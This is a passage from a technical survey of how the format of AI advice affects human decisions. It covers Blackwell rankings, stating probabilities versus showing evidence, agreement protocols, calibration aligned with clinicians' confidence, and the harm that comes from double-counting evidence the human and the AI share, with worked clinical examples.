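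A developer might also want a range of products in which each format lets the user work out what any less accurate format would show. With two formats, this is always possible in principle: if one set of error rates ranks above another in the Blackwell order, there are signals with those error rates in which the better one reveals the worse one's output. *Information Hierarchies*, by Brooks and colleagues, shows that this can be impossible with four formats. In the counterexample, two formats that are unranked against each other both rank above a basic format and below a full one. For some error rates, no set of signals lets every format reveal the output of those ranked below it. A developer who first sets an accuracy target for each product may therefore be unable to ensure that every upgrade preserves the information in the product it replaces.

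### Advice that arrives in stages

Advice can arrive over hours or days, with decisions to make along the way. *Dynamic Signals* (Whitmeyer and Williams, 2024) extends the theorem to this setting, assuming that the person remembers everything they have seen. One sequence of signals is at least as valuable as another in every such problem, whatever other sequence of evidence the person has, if and only if the first satisfies reveal-or-refine relative to the second in every period.

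The proof follows the single-period one. If the condition fails in some period, then by the original theorem, some H reverses the ranking in a problem where only that period's action matters. If the condition holds in every period, someone with the better sequence always knows what the other sequence would have shown or already knows the state, so they can copy any plan available under the other sequence.

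Suppose one AI system shows a label when the patient arrives, and another shows the underlying score the next morning. The score determines the label, but the second system gives its user no information on the first day, so neither system ranks above the other for every user. A system that showed the label on arrival and the score the next morning would rank above both.

Accuracy is an even poorer guide when advice comes in stages. Whitmeyer and Williams give an example in which it is better to see the less accurate of two signals first. In medical terms, suppose 80% of patients have a disease. An operation scores 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, while medication scores 0.9 for a sick patient and 1 for a healthy one. One AI finding is right three times in four and another two times in three, and their errors are unrelated. The clinician sees one finding, then either acts immediately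 or waits for the other, which lowers the score by 0.02.

The operation is the better choice only if both findings indicate disease. If the first finding doesn't, the second can't change the decision, so the clinician prescribes medication immediately. If the first does, it is worth waiting for the second. The first finding indicates disease in 65% of patients if the more accurate finding comes first and 60% if the less accurate one does. The final treatments are the same in either order, so showing the less accurate finding first spares 5 patients in 100 the wait. The gain is only 0.001 per patient, but it shows that a Blackwell ranking doesn't determine the order in which to show findings.

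The reversal can't happen if the more accurate finding refines the other, because a clinician who saw it first would also know the other finding's result and could use it to decide whether to wait. Whitmeyer and Williams prove that showing one finding first, with both available later, is better in every problem and with any other evidence if and only if that finding satisfies reveal-or-refine against the other.

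Both versions of the theorem assume that the person gets their other evidence regardless of the advice. Any advice is a refinement of no advice, but in the earlier example of mild and severe conditions, advice made decisions worse because the clinician stopped investigating. So a hospital that cares only about the decisions can't rely on refinement to rank formats if the format affects how much evidence its clinicians gather.

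### When the designer has to learn about H

Reveal-or-refine does not rank most of the pairs a developer would want to compare, such as a score and a heat map, a label and an artefact flag, or a new model and an old one, so it looks too demanding to be useful. The H that reverses a ranking may also be contrived, since few clinicians have, for example, a colleague who knows the biopsy result but will say only whether the screen is right.

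A ranking outside the theorem's condition may still be reliable, but accuracy figures and payoffs alone can't justify it for all users, so the developer has to find out something about H. The H that reversed the ranking of the 85% and 82% labels was an ordinary reading of the same scan, so such reversals aren't confined to contrived cases.

A developer who knows only part of H can sometimes rank formats without considering every possible H. If the AI analyses a blood sample and the clinician looks at a scan, their errors may be nearly unrelated, in which case the Blackwell order is a reasonable guide. If the hospital has a record of clinicians' past decisions, it can use the measure that Guo and colleagues propose to estimate how much each format would add to the information in those decisions.

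A developer who knows nothing about H could instead rank formats by their worst case. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) studies how to combine sources when the correlation between them is unknown. In the scan example, the developer would hold fixed the accuracy of each format and of the clinician's reading, then find the correlation between them that gives the lowest payoff. That payoff is 0.85 for the 85% label, 0.82 for the 82% label and 0.77 for the artefact flag. This produces a complete ranking, but the flag comes last because in the worst case it is unrelated to the clinician's errors. In the original example it identified nearly all of them and raised the payoff to 0.87. The worst-case ranking therefore protects against redundant advice but undervalues formats that are useful only alongside the human's own evidence.

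These comparisons all concern a single decision-maker, but a court may show the same risk score to a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, each of whom reacts to what the others are likely to do. *Comparison of Oracles* (Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang, 2025) studies public announcements to several people who each have private information. It ranks one source above another if the first can reproduce the second's full set of equilibrium outcomes in every game. This test differs from asking which source is worth more to one reader, so showing that a format is better for a judge deciding alone does not establish that it is better when all three see it.

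## Stating a probability versus showing the evidence

A probability is the obvious short summary of what an AI system has found. The system's probabilities are *calibrated* if 70% of the patients for whom it reports 70% have the disease, and likewise for every other figure it reports. Calibration alone is a weak requirement, because a system that reported the overall disease rate for everyone would meet it. The most informative calibrated figure is the probability of disease given all of the AI's evidence, X:

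p = P(disease | X)

A reader with no other evidence loses nothing by seeing p instead of X. The expected payoff of each action is p times its payoff for a sick patient plus (1 − p) times its payoff for a healthy one, so the evidence can affect the choice only through p, and V(p) = V(X). With more than two states, the same is true of a list of each state's probability.

A reader who has private information H but sees only "70%" can lose a great deal. Two films may both lead to 70% for different reasons, and H may make one more worrying and the other less so, but the reader can't tell which film it was.

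### One bit each

The loss is greatest in the exclusive-or case. Suppose the AI sees the result of one fair coin toss, a human sees the result of another, and the state is whether the two results differ. The human's coin is equally likely to match the AI's or not, so the AI's honest probability that they differ is always 50%, whichever result it sees.

| What the human has | Chance of naming the state correctly |
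|---|---|
| Own coin | 50% |
| AI's probability | 50% |
| Own coin and AI's probability | 50% |
| Own coin and AI's coin | 100% |

The AI's probability is perfectly calibrated and uses all of the AI's evidence, yet it is worth nothing to the human. The AI's coin is just as useless on its own, but seeing it is worth 0.50 to the human.

The result changes if the human's coin lands heads 51% of the time. The AI then reports 49% if its coin lands heads and 51% if it lands tails. A human who knows how the AI computes this figure can infer the AI's coin and therefore know the state for certain. A probability therefore loses information only when different evidence leads to the same number. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2023) cites a theorem by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis that such coincidences almost never happen in problems drawn at random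 in a natural way, so one exchange of exact probabilities reveals everything.

In a clinic, a stated probability is little help in recovering the evidence behind it. Rounding would hide the difference between 49% and 51%, and no clinician could work back from an exact figure such as 70.31% to the film it was based on.

### When a probability is enough

A probability loses nothing for a reader with H if, given p and H, the rest of the AI's evidence says nothing more about the state:

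P(disease | p, H, X) = P(disease | p, H)

If this condition holds, V(p,H) equals V(X,H) in every decision. If it fails, the evidence is worth more than the probability in at least one decision. The condition is easier to meet than reveal-or-refine because it concerns one particular H, while reveal-or-refine covers every H.

Conditional independence is enough to satisfy it when there are two states. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, prove this by converting probabilities to odds. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds of disease by a fixed factor, and the AI's probability reveals the combined factor for everything it has seen. A clinician who has formed a separate probability can combine the two with

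odds given both = (AI's odds × clinician's odds) / prior odds.

If 10% of patients have the disease and the AI and the clinician each arrive at 50%, their joint evidence gives odds of 1 × 1 ÷ (1/9) = 9, or 90%, whereas averaging the two figures would give 50%. In the earlier example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand, the AI would report its flag as a probability of only 6.5%, but a clinician with a flag of their own could use that figure to reach 83.1%. A probability can therefore convey all of the AI's information even when the two sides' evidence is complementary.

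The condition also holds if the AI has already seen everything the clinician has, because p then takes H into account. It holds too for the two disease markers that are universal complements. The AI reports 54.5% if its marker is raised and 44.4% if not, so the clinician can tell from the figure whether the marker is raised.

Stating only a probability, p, fails when the decision-maker's private information, H, changes the meaning of the evidence combined in p. Suppose half of the patients are sick and ten laboratories have each reported "disease" or "no disease" for the same patient. Each laboratory has a one in ten chance of being always right, and otherwise its reports are no better than a coin toss. Only the clinician knows which laboratories are reliable. The AI's probability, based on the ten reports, favours the right answer about 62% of the time. A clinician who sees the reports with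 the laboratories' names is right 83% of the time, because there is a 65% chance that at least one laboratory is reliable, and she can guess otherwise.

In *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026) study how much extra data makes up for not knowing which source produced each report. They prove that the multiple needed is at most proportional to 1/ε, where ε measures how far the average source is from useless. The proof assumes two possible states and no sources that point the wrong way. In this example, a reader of unnamed reports would need about 90 of them to be right as often as a reader of ten named ones. More data can therefore replace knowledge of the sources, but a clinician with one patient usually can't order 80 more reports.

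### Exchanging probabilities until they agree

Exchanging probabilities repeatedly might recover information that a single probability leaves out. In the usual model, the AI reports its probability, the human revises their own and reports it, the AI revises in turn, and so on, without either showing the other any evidence. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal reasoners with the same prior must hold the same probability once their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning each knows the other's, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

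The earlier kidney example shows how this exchange can work. A surgeon's scan shows a tumour on the left, but one scan in ten is a mirror image, and only the AI knows whether this one is. The AI first reports a 50% probability that the tumour is in the left kidney, which does not help the surgeon. The surgeon replies with 90%. The AI can infer from this reply that the scan shows the left side, so it now reports 100% if the scan is normal and 0% if it is mirrored. This third message settles the question, which the first two probabilities together could not do.

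If half of the scans are mirrored, however, the surgeon's own probability is also 50%, so the two agree from the start and learn nothing from each other. Kong and Schoenebeck call this a *false consensus*. It can also occur after someone changes their mind. In the earlier example of shadows, fluid and drug histories, a clinician who starts at 50% hears the AI report 60% and moves to 60%. The exchange ends there, although their combined evidence would support a decision that is right 80% of the time.

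Agreement is more reliable when the two sides' evidence is substitutable. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that false consensus can't occur if the evidence is conditionally independent. Frongillo and colleagues prove a similar result under a broader condition, *rectangle substitutes*. Under squared-error scoring, this condition requires that the AI's evidence reduce the error no more for someone who has the human's evidence than for someone who doesn't, however far the messages have narrowed down what each party might have seen. The coins violate the condition as badly as possible, since the AI's coin reduces the expected squared error by 0.25 for someone with the human's coin and by zero for someone without it.

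The guarantee is loose. If the two probabilities typically differ by only 0.2 percentage points, the theorem ensures only that they are typically within about 32 points of the fully informed probability. To guarantee 10 points, the parties would have to agree to within about 0.006 percentage points. These are worst cases, and one exchange is enough under conditional independence. Still, near-agreement does not by itself prove that the probabilities are accurate.

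These results also assume ideal reasoners. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces that assumption with a weaker one and applies it to a doctor who notices things that are hard to enter into a model, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Each party's figures must be calibrated given the other's last reply. For example, among patients for whom the doctor has just said 30% and the model now reports 40%, 40% must have the disease. An algorithm can adapt any predictive model to meet this requirement. If the doctor meets it too, the two agree to within 10 percentage points for 90% of patients after at most 1,000 rounds. Agreement may come sooner, but that limit is far too high to reassure a busy clinic. The proof also does not show that doctors' replies are calibrated in this way.

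*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows that the agreed predictions are at least as accurate as the best rule of some type that uses both parties' evidence, provided a *weak-learning* condition holds. The condition requires that whenever a joint rule of that type beats a constant guess, some rule based on one party's evidence alone also beats it, at least slightly. Linear rules, which add up weighted pieces of evidence, satisfy the condition, so the agreed predictions are at least as accurate as the best weighted sum of everything both parties know. But in the coin example, the best weighted sum is a constant 50%, so the guarantee only ensures that the agreed predictions are no less accurate than always guessing 50%.

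Even with linear rules, the opening predictions may not be enough. Suppose a nurse has a blood-pressure reading and the AI's only information is that the cuff reads 10 points too high. The AI's opening estimate is the average for all patients, so the nurse can't learn about the cuff error from it. Once the nurse replies with an estimate based on the reading, the AI can correct that estimate.

A clinician and an AI could also exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) finds that this exchange can take arbitrarily many messages even in problems that a short message would solve. It also proves that the earlier substitutes and weak-learning conditions hold only in problems where a message of limited length is enough. So when the clinician can safely rely on agreement with the AI, the AI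 could usually have sent the relevant information directly.

Repeated exchange also requires each party to reason about why the other's figure moved. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave language models private signals and let them trade in a prediction market. The typical market combined the signals well in easy problems but did worse when the problem required more than two levels of reasoning about other traders' reasoning, a limit similar to that of people. Letting the models talk freely before trading did not improve accuracy.

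### Calibrated confidence and the clinician's own

Most AI systems report a single probability and leave the clinician to combine it with their own view. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, show that even when the probability is calibrated, there may be no sensible-looking way to combine the two that works well. They assume that a rational decision-maker never becomes less willing to treat when their own confidence or the AI's goes up.

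Suppose an old lung scar can cause both a cough and a bright patch on the film. A clinician who hears the cough becomes more suspicious of active disease, and an AI that detects the patch raises its probability of disease. The four combinations of cough or no cough and patch or no patch are equally common, and the table gives the true probability of disease for each.

| | AI reports 40% (no patch) | AI reports 60% (patch) |
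|---|---|---|
| Clinician doubtful (no cough) | 10% | 80% |
| Clinician suspicious (cough) | 70% | 40% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, because the average is 40% in the left column and 60% in the right. The clinician's suspicion also helps predict disease on average, since 55% of suspicious cases and 45% of doubtful ones have it. But when the AI's probability is high and the clinician is also suspicious, a scar is the likely explanation. The best policy is to treat when exactly one of the two signals points to disease, which is right 75% of the time. A clinician who follows the seemingly rational rule can be right at most 70% of the time, by treating everyone except patients with neither signal. An ideal reader who knew the table would break the rule, but a clinician would have to learn to trust the AI less when it gives a higher probability.

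The proposed remedy, *human-alignment*, requires that the true probability of disease never fall as either party's confidence rises. A developer can achieve it by calibrating the AI separately at each level of human confidence. In the example, the clinician would first record "doubtful" or "suspicious", and the AI would then report 10%, 80%, 70% or 40%, depending on the case. The clinician could treat whenever the figure was above 50% and be right 75% of the time.

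Recalibration requires the clinician to commit to a view before seeing the advice, and the developer to have outcome data for every confidence level. It also uses only the clinician's confidence, not the evidence behind it. In the coin example, the human's confidence is always 50%, so recalibration would leave the AI's figure at 50% too.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for misalignment in existing data on 15,063 predictions by 471 people across four tasks. Alignment was closest when people identified cities from photographs, which was the only task in which assisted people outperformed the AI alone. It was worst when they guessed people's incomes from census data. The four tasks differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that alignment caused the difference in performance.

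*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with 703 online participants. In each of 24 rounds, the computer picked a card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The participant saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the picked card's colour and stated their confidence. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could revise both answers. A correct final guess earned a point, worth £0.12 at the end, and a wrong one lost a point.

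Three groups of about 100 people had the same perfectly calibrated AI but saw different selections of cards. The first group saw too many black cards when the pile was redder than the AI's figure suggested, and too many red cards when it was less red. At any given AI figure, people who felt less sure of red were therefore more likely to be looking at a red pile, which is misalignment. The second group saw cards with the opposite bias, and the third saw an unbiased selection. A fourth group saw cards with the same bias as the first, but the AI's figures were recalibrated at each level of human confidence, using data from another 302 participants.

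| Group | Largest alignment error |
|---|---|
| Misleading bias | 0.20 |
| Misleading bias, recalibrated AI | 0.12 |
| Opposite bias | 0.10 |
| No bias | 0.06 |

When participants' first guess was not the best one for the pile, the two well-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than the misaligned group. Recalibration raised the share of best final guesses by only about 2 percentage points, whether or not the first guess was the best one. The evidence for that gain was strong when the first guess was the best one, but only about 2.6 to 1 when it was not.

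The smaller figure is the better estimate of what a developer could achieve, because the recalibrated and misaligned groups had the same kind of evidence and differed only in the AI's figures. The larger figure mixes the effect of better advice with that of different private information, because making the groups better aligned also changed the evidence people saw. The researchers excluded between 9 and 20 people per group for unusual answers to test questions, which adds some uncertainty to such a small effect.

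The theory's limit on sensible use does not explain the 15-point difference either. The researchers calculated that the best accuracy a rational participant could have reached barely differed between groups. Alignment may have helped more by making the advice easier to use than by raising that limit.

### What it costs to show the evidence

Showing the evidence is worthwhile if V(X,H) − V(p,H) exceeds the burden of reading it. That difference is zero whenever a clinician would decide just as well with the probability and their own information. Reading the evidence then takes time without improving the decision, and the clinician may also misread it.

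In the scan example, an 85% accurate label with errors unrelated to the clinician's adds 0.118 to the payoff. Suppose the system shows the findings behind the label instead, and the clinician draws the opposite conclusion from them one time in ten, at random. The clinician's reading of the findings is then right only 78% of the time and adds 0.092, so misreading reduces the value of the advice by more than a fifth. The same error rate matters much less in the kidney example with half of the scans mirrored. A surgeon who misreads one mirror-image warning in ten still picks the right kidney 90% of the time, compared with 50% using the AI's probability.

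An explanation that repeats what the clinician has already seen also has drawbacks. A heat map over a patch the radiologist has already noticed takes time to check, and the radiologist may mistake it for a second piece of evidence. Collina, Gupta and colleagues propose exchanging predictions partly because experiments with explanations have had mixed results, and flawed explanations can mislead people.

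Detailed advice also takes longer to learn to use. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, study someone who learns the right response to each combination of their own confidence and the AI's by seeing how cases turn out. With four levels of human confidence and 100 possible AI figures, there are 400 combinations. In the worst case, the total loss from mistakes during learning grows at least with the square root of that number, which makes it about five times as large with 100 AI figures as with four. Under perfect alignment, the person needs to learn only a cutoff for each level of their own confidence, and the number of AI figures no longer matters. The paper assumes that the person eventually learns the right answer in every case, but clinicians often don't for patients who go untreated.

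These drawbacks are a reason to show less evidence, but not necessarily to show only a probability. Useful evidence can be brief, like the single bit of the AI's coin or the word "mirrored". In the drug-history example, the clinician needs to know only whether the film shows a shadow or fluid. A system that reports its probability and the one or two findings whose meaning depends on the patient's history could supply most of what the probability leaves out, if the developer knows what kind of history to expect.

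## Evidence that the human and the AI share

A clinician and an AI system often work partly from the same evidence. Both may read today's blood results, while only the clinician examines the patient and only the AI reads ten years of old records. Some of the information behind the AI's advice is then new to the clinician and some is not, and a clinician who sees only the advice can't easily separate the two. Amin and colleagues model this with a single number, the *overlap*, which is the share of the evidence behind the AI's advice that the human already has.

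### A model of shared cues

The state in the model is a quantity, such as the severity of a patient's illness, and the human tries to estimate it with as little squared error as possible. The evidence consists of many *cues*. Each cue equals the true severity plus a random error, and the errors of different cues are unrelated. The human and the AI each see some of the cues and average the ones they see, and the AI reports its average.

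*Precision* is 1 divided by the variance of an error, so more precise evidence has smaller errors. The precisions of unrelated evidence add, so ten equally good cues are twice as precise as five. τ0 is the precision of what everyone knows before seeing any cue, τH is the precision of the average of the human's cues, and τA is the precision of the average of the AI's cues. An ideal reader's expected squared error is 1 divided by the total precision of the evidence, which gives 1/(τ0 + τH) for the human alone.

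The overlap, λ, is the number of cues that both parties have, divided by the number that the AI has. If λ is zero, the human can simply add τA to the total. Otherwise part of the AI's average, F, repeats the human's average, H, and an ideal reader has to take that part out. The shared cues make the two errors move together. When H is too high by one unit, F is too high by λ units on average. Subtracting λH from F removes this common movement, and dividing by 1 − λ puts the remainder back on the original scale:

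U = (F − λH) / (1 − λ)

The error in U is unrelated to the error in H, so U is the new information in the advice. To find its precision, τU, write F as λH + (1 − λ)U and add up the variances:

1/τA = λ²/τH + (1 − λ)²/τU

Solving for τU gives what Amin and colleagues call the incremental precision:

τU = (1 − λ)² / (1/τA − λ²/τH)

The marginal value of the advice is the resulting fall in expected squared error:

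V(F,H) − V(H) = 1/(τ0 + τH) − 1/(τ0 + τH + τU)

For an ideal reader, this value rises with the AI's precision and falls with the overlap and with the human's own precision. The overlap can't exceed τH/τA, because the AI can't share more cues than the human has.

### All the AI's cues, or only the unseen ones

A hypothetical clinician has five cues: four results from the patient's current file and one finding from a physical examination. The AI has the same four results and six cues from old records that the clinician has not read. Each cue has a precision of 0.2, and the prior precision is 1. The clinician's cues have a total precision of 1, and the AI's have a total of 2. The overlap, the share of the AI's cues that the clinician also has, is 4/10 = 0.4.

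The AI could report the average of all ten of its cues, or only the average of the six that the clinician lacks.

| The AI reports | Precision of the report | Standalone value | Ideal clinician's error with the report | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten cues | 2 | 0.667 | 0.327 | 0.173 |
| Average of the six unseen cues | 1.2 | 0.545 | 0.3125 | 0.188 |

The full average is clearly better for someone with no other evidence, and it ranks higher in the Blackwell order, but the shorter report is better for the clinician, whose error without advice is 0.5. Both formats are substitutes for the clinician's evidence, so the ranking of two formats can reverse even when neither is a complement.

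The full average contains all the information in the shorter report, but the clinician can't fully recover it. By the formula, the full average's incremental precision is 0.36/0.34, or about 1.06, rather than 1.2. When the clinician subtracts 0.4 times her own average, she also subtracts part of the examination finding, which was never in the AI's average, and this adds the finding's error to the result. The loss occurs because the clinician and the AI have each reduced their evidence to one figure. A clinician who remembered the four file results separately, and knew that the AI had used exactly those, could subtract them and would find the two reports equally useful.

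The same holds for other values in this model. The average of the unseen cues has precision (1 − λ)τA, which is always at least the incremental precision of the full average. The two are equal only if no cues overlap or the AI has every cue the human has.

Here, a benchmark that tests the AI alone would favor the version that is worse for the clinician. Suppose an AI starts with only the six old records, and an update gives it access to the current file. The update raises the AI's standalone value from 0.545 to 0.667, but it also raises the error of an ideal clinician who uses the AI from 0.3125 to 0.327.

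The shorter report depends on a correct guess about what the clinician has read. Suppose a colleague has examined the patient but has not opened the file. With the full average, the colleague's error is 0.3125. With the average of the six old records, it is 0.417, because that average leaves out the file results. Neither report is safe for every user, as the reveal-or-refine condition implies. A system that showed separate averages for the current file and the old records would serve both people. The colleague could combine them into the full average, and the clinician who had read the file could ignore the file average.

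### Counting shared evidence twice

An ideal reader of the full average knows the overlap and corrects for it. Amin and colleagues also model a person with *correlation neglect*, who knows how precise each average is but treats the averages' errors as unrelated. This person's estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean, H and F, with weights proportional to τ0, τH and τA, respectively.

In the example, the weights are 0.25 on the prior mean, 0.25 on the clinician's average and 0.5 on the AI's. The examination finding and each old record get a weight of 0.05. Each of the four file results gets 0.05 through the clinician's average and another 0.05 through the AI's, so it counts twice. An ideal reader of the same two averages would put only 0.10 on the clinician's and 0.58 on the AI's, because the AI's average already includes four of the clinician's five cues.

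With T = τ0 + τH + τA, the expected squared error under correlation neglect is

1/T + 2λτA/T²

The first term is the error the person expects. The second is the extra error from the overlap, which arises because there is less new information and because the person double-counts the shared evidence. In the example, T is 4, so the clinician expects an error of 0.25, but the actual error is 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35.

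| Who decides, and with what | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 0.500 |
| Clinician who neglects correlation, with the full average | 0.350 |
| AI alone | 0.333 |
| Ideal clinician, with the full average | 0.327 |
| Either clinician, with the average of the unseen cues | 0.3125 |

When the clinician neglects the correlation between her errors and the AI's, the full average no longer produces a team gain, because the AI would do better alone. The average of the unseen cues does produce one. She wrongly assumes that the errors in any advice are unrelated to her own, but for this average the assumption is correct. Her error with it is 0.3125, the lowest anyone could reach with all 11 cues. The choice of format changes her error by 0.0375, compared with 0.014 for an ideal clinician.

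The improvement over the unaided human is still the marginal value minus a misuse penalty, as Amin and colleagues showed. For squared error, the penalty is the average squared gap between the person's estimate and an ideal reader's. The ideal estimate's remaining error is uncorrelated with everything the reader has seen, so departing from that estimate raises the average loss by the average squared size of the departure. In the example, the marginal value is 0.173 and the penalty is 0.023, so the improvement is 0.15. With the unseen cues alone, the penalty is zero.

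### When the advice does harm

Advice makes matters worse when the misuse penalty exceeds the marginal value. Subtracting the unaided human's error from the error with advice gives

τA × [(2λ − 1)(τ0 + τH) − τA] / [T²(τ0 + τH)]

The sign depends only on the square bracket. If the overlap is at most 1/2, the bracket is negative, and advice from an AI of any precision helps a person who neglects correlation. If the overlap is above 1/2, the advice helps only when the AI's precision exceeds (2λ − 1)(τ0 + τH). The cutoff is 1/2 because, when the AI is very weak, counting a shared cue twice does about as much harm as a new cue does good, so the advice helps only if at least half of its cues are new.

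Suppose the AI in the example has just four cues: three of the file results and one old record. The overlap is 0.75 and the AI's precision is 0.8. An ideal clinician who received the average of these four cues would reduce her error from 0.5 to 0.478. For a clinician who neglects correlation, the error would rise to 0.510, which is worse than having no AI. If the AI passed on only the old record, either clinician's error would fall to 0.455, lower than with the average of all four cues.

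At an overlap of 0.75, the AI does the most harm when its precision is 0.4, where the error reaches 0.521. The error returns to 0.5 only when the AI is as precise as the clinician. A hospital that tried an early version of such a system might therefore get worse results, and a somewhat better version might still do harm.

For a team gain, the person using the advice must also outperform the AI. Under correlation neglect this requires

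2λτA(τ0 + τA) < τH(τ0 + τH + τA)

so the AI must not be too precise. No value of τA satisfies both conditions unless the overlap is below 1/2 + τH/[2(τ0 + τH)], which is 0.75 in the example. The table shows the results when the prior and the clinician's evidence each have a precision of 1.

| Overlap | Advice helps the clinician if the AI's precision is above | Team gain if the AI's precision is | Highest possible precision at this overlap |
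|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | below 2.56 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 0 | below 1.71 | 2.5 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.21 | 1.67 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 to 1.06 | 1.43 |
| 0.80 | 1.20 | never | 1.25 |

The last column follows from the limit λ ≤ τH/τA. At that limit, the AI has every cue the human has, so even an ideal reader could add nothing to its estimate.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people keep neglecting correlation, because at any positive overlap the AI does better alone once its precision passes some threshold. This conclusion holds only if the AI can keep finding new cues. Suppose only five cues exist in digital form, and the clinician has two of them plus three that no computer can read. The overlap is 0.4, but the AI's precision can never exceed 1, well below the table's threshold of 1.71. A clinician who double-counts the shared cues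 still reaches an error of 0.422 with the AI's help, compared with 0.5 for either alone.

### How much the assumptions matter

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a later 2026 paper by the same six researchers, keeps the cues but replaces the estimate of a quantity with a yes-or-no answer. The two answers are equally likely at the start. The cutoff for harm is again 1/2 for someone who takes the AI's evidence at face value, but team gains remain possible at every overlap below 1. With even prior odds, the answer depends only on how someone weighs the two sources against each other, so overconfidence in the combined evidence does not change it.

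Putting the precisions from the ten-cue example into their formulas gives the same order as before. The clinician alone is right 76.0% of the time. With the full average, she is right 83.9% of the time if she neglects correlation and 84.5% if she accounts for it. The AI alone is right 84.1% of the time, and the clinician with the unseen cues is right 85.3% of the time. The assisted clinicians' accuracies differ by less than 1.5 percentage points, so a trial would need many thousands of decisions to detect the difference.

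The original model assumes that people know how reliable the AI is and weigh it accordingly. If they don't, misjudging its reliability can offset the mistake of neglecting shared evidence. If a clinician treats the average of the harmful four-cue AI as half as precise as it is, the error falls from 0.510 to 0.486, and the harm becomes a small benefit. With the ten-cue AI, the same distrust raises the error from 0.350 to 0.367, because a clinician who neglects the shared evidence already gives that AI too little weight.

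Kong and colleagues find the same pattern. In their model, the person multiplies the AI's evidence by a trust factor β, and a weak AI does harm when the overlap exceeds 1 − β/2. Halving trust from its normal level of β = 1 raises this cutoff from 0.5 to 0.75, while increasing it to 1.5 lowers the cutoff to 0.25. But low trust also leads people to underuse a strong AI, so the AI needs a smaller advantage over the person to do better alone than the two do together. Training clinicians to trust an AI exactly as much as its accuracy warrants could therefore make their decisions worse if they still double-count the evidence they share with it.

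A related assumption is that the person uses their information, H, in the same way whatever the AI shows. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an experiment in which this assumption did not hold. People who saw the AI's reasoning made less use of what only they knew.

It is less clear whether the overlap stays the same as AI improves. Amin and colleagues argue that it stays roughly constant. If the AI draws its cues at random from a large fixed pool, and the human has 30% of that pool, then the human will have about 30% of the AI's cues whether the AI draws a hundred or a thousand. They accept that the overlap would change if the AI gained access to a new kind of data or if people shifted their attention. Both seem likely in a hospital. A new sensor adds cues that no clinician has, and a clinician who comes to rely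 on the AI to read the patient's file may stop reading it.

Overlap appears to vary between AI systems and between subject areas. Kong and colleagues estimated it using data from online workers who answered multiple-choice questions before and after consulting one of two older language models. The estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. With the two models pooled, it was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. All of these estimates are far below 1/2, so this theoretical model would not predict harm from double-counting in any of these cases. The estimates are based on people's stated confidence and the language models' average accuracy on each question, which are rough proxies for the evidence behind an answer. They also provide little information about overlap in medicine, where a radiologist and an AI may look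 at the same film.

The same data suggest that the workers did not ignore the overlap completely. The model fitted their choices far better when it assumed they made at least some allowance for overlap, though the overlap was too small to show how much. The workers also gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises an earlier study which found that professional radiologists also give the AI too little weight, and that they ignore the dependence between its evidence and their own.

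People may also learn from experience. The clinician in the model makes the same mistake with every patient, and Amin and colleagues leave repeated use to later work. Even partial learning would help. If the clinician in the ten-cue example came to believe that the overlap was 0.2, when it is really 0.4, her error would fall from 0.350 to 0.334, which removes about two-thirds of the misuse penalty. To learn this, she would have to find out how her patients fared and notice that agreement with the AI was weaker evidence that she was right than she had assumed.

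### Independent errors are not the best case

In the cue model, the designer can do no better than zero overlap, because the two errors are unrelated when no cues are shared, and shared cues can only push them in the same direction. The formula for incremental precision also applies to any two normally distributed errors if λ is the average change in the AI's error per unit change in the human's. This λ can be negative. If it is −0.2, so that the AI tends to be slightly too low when the clinician is too high, an AI of precision 2 has an incremental precision of 3.1. An ideal clinician's error then falls to 0.195, compared with 0.25 when the errors are unrelated.

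Cheng and Börgers prove a broader result for two advisers who each say "yes" or "no" about which of two states holds. For given accuracies, independent errors are never the most informative in the Blackwell sense. There is always another way for the errors to be related that makes the advisers disagree more often and is at least as useful for every decision and more useful for some.

In one of their examples, one adviser is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Here we treat the first as an AI and the second as a clinician, and we add the earlier option of a further test worth 0.75.

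| Relation between the two | They agree on | An agreed diagnosis is right | Best payoff with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's finding is a noisy copy of the AI's | 67 patients in 100 | 80% | 0.800 |
| Unrelated errors | 56 | 86% | 0.810 |
| More disagreement | 45 | 94% | 0.837 |
| Never both wrong | 40 | 100% | 0.850 |

Each row ranks above the previous one in the Blackwell order. As the two disagree more, they are wrong together less often, so their agreement becomes stronger evidence. The clinician acts when they agree and orders the test when they don't. If there were no test and both kinds of mistake lowered the payoff equally, she would follow the AI, and the payoff would be 0.80 in every row.

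The payoff in the scan example could improve in the same way. The 85% accurate label gave a payoff of 0.888 when its errors were unrelated to the clinician's. If the label were instead right on all 23 scans that she misreads, and all 15 of its errors were on scans that she reads correctly, the payoff would be 0.905.

Disagreement itself can also be informative, as in the exclusive-or examples. The cue model can't produce that pattern because its errors are related in the same way in every state.

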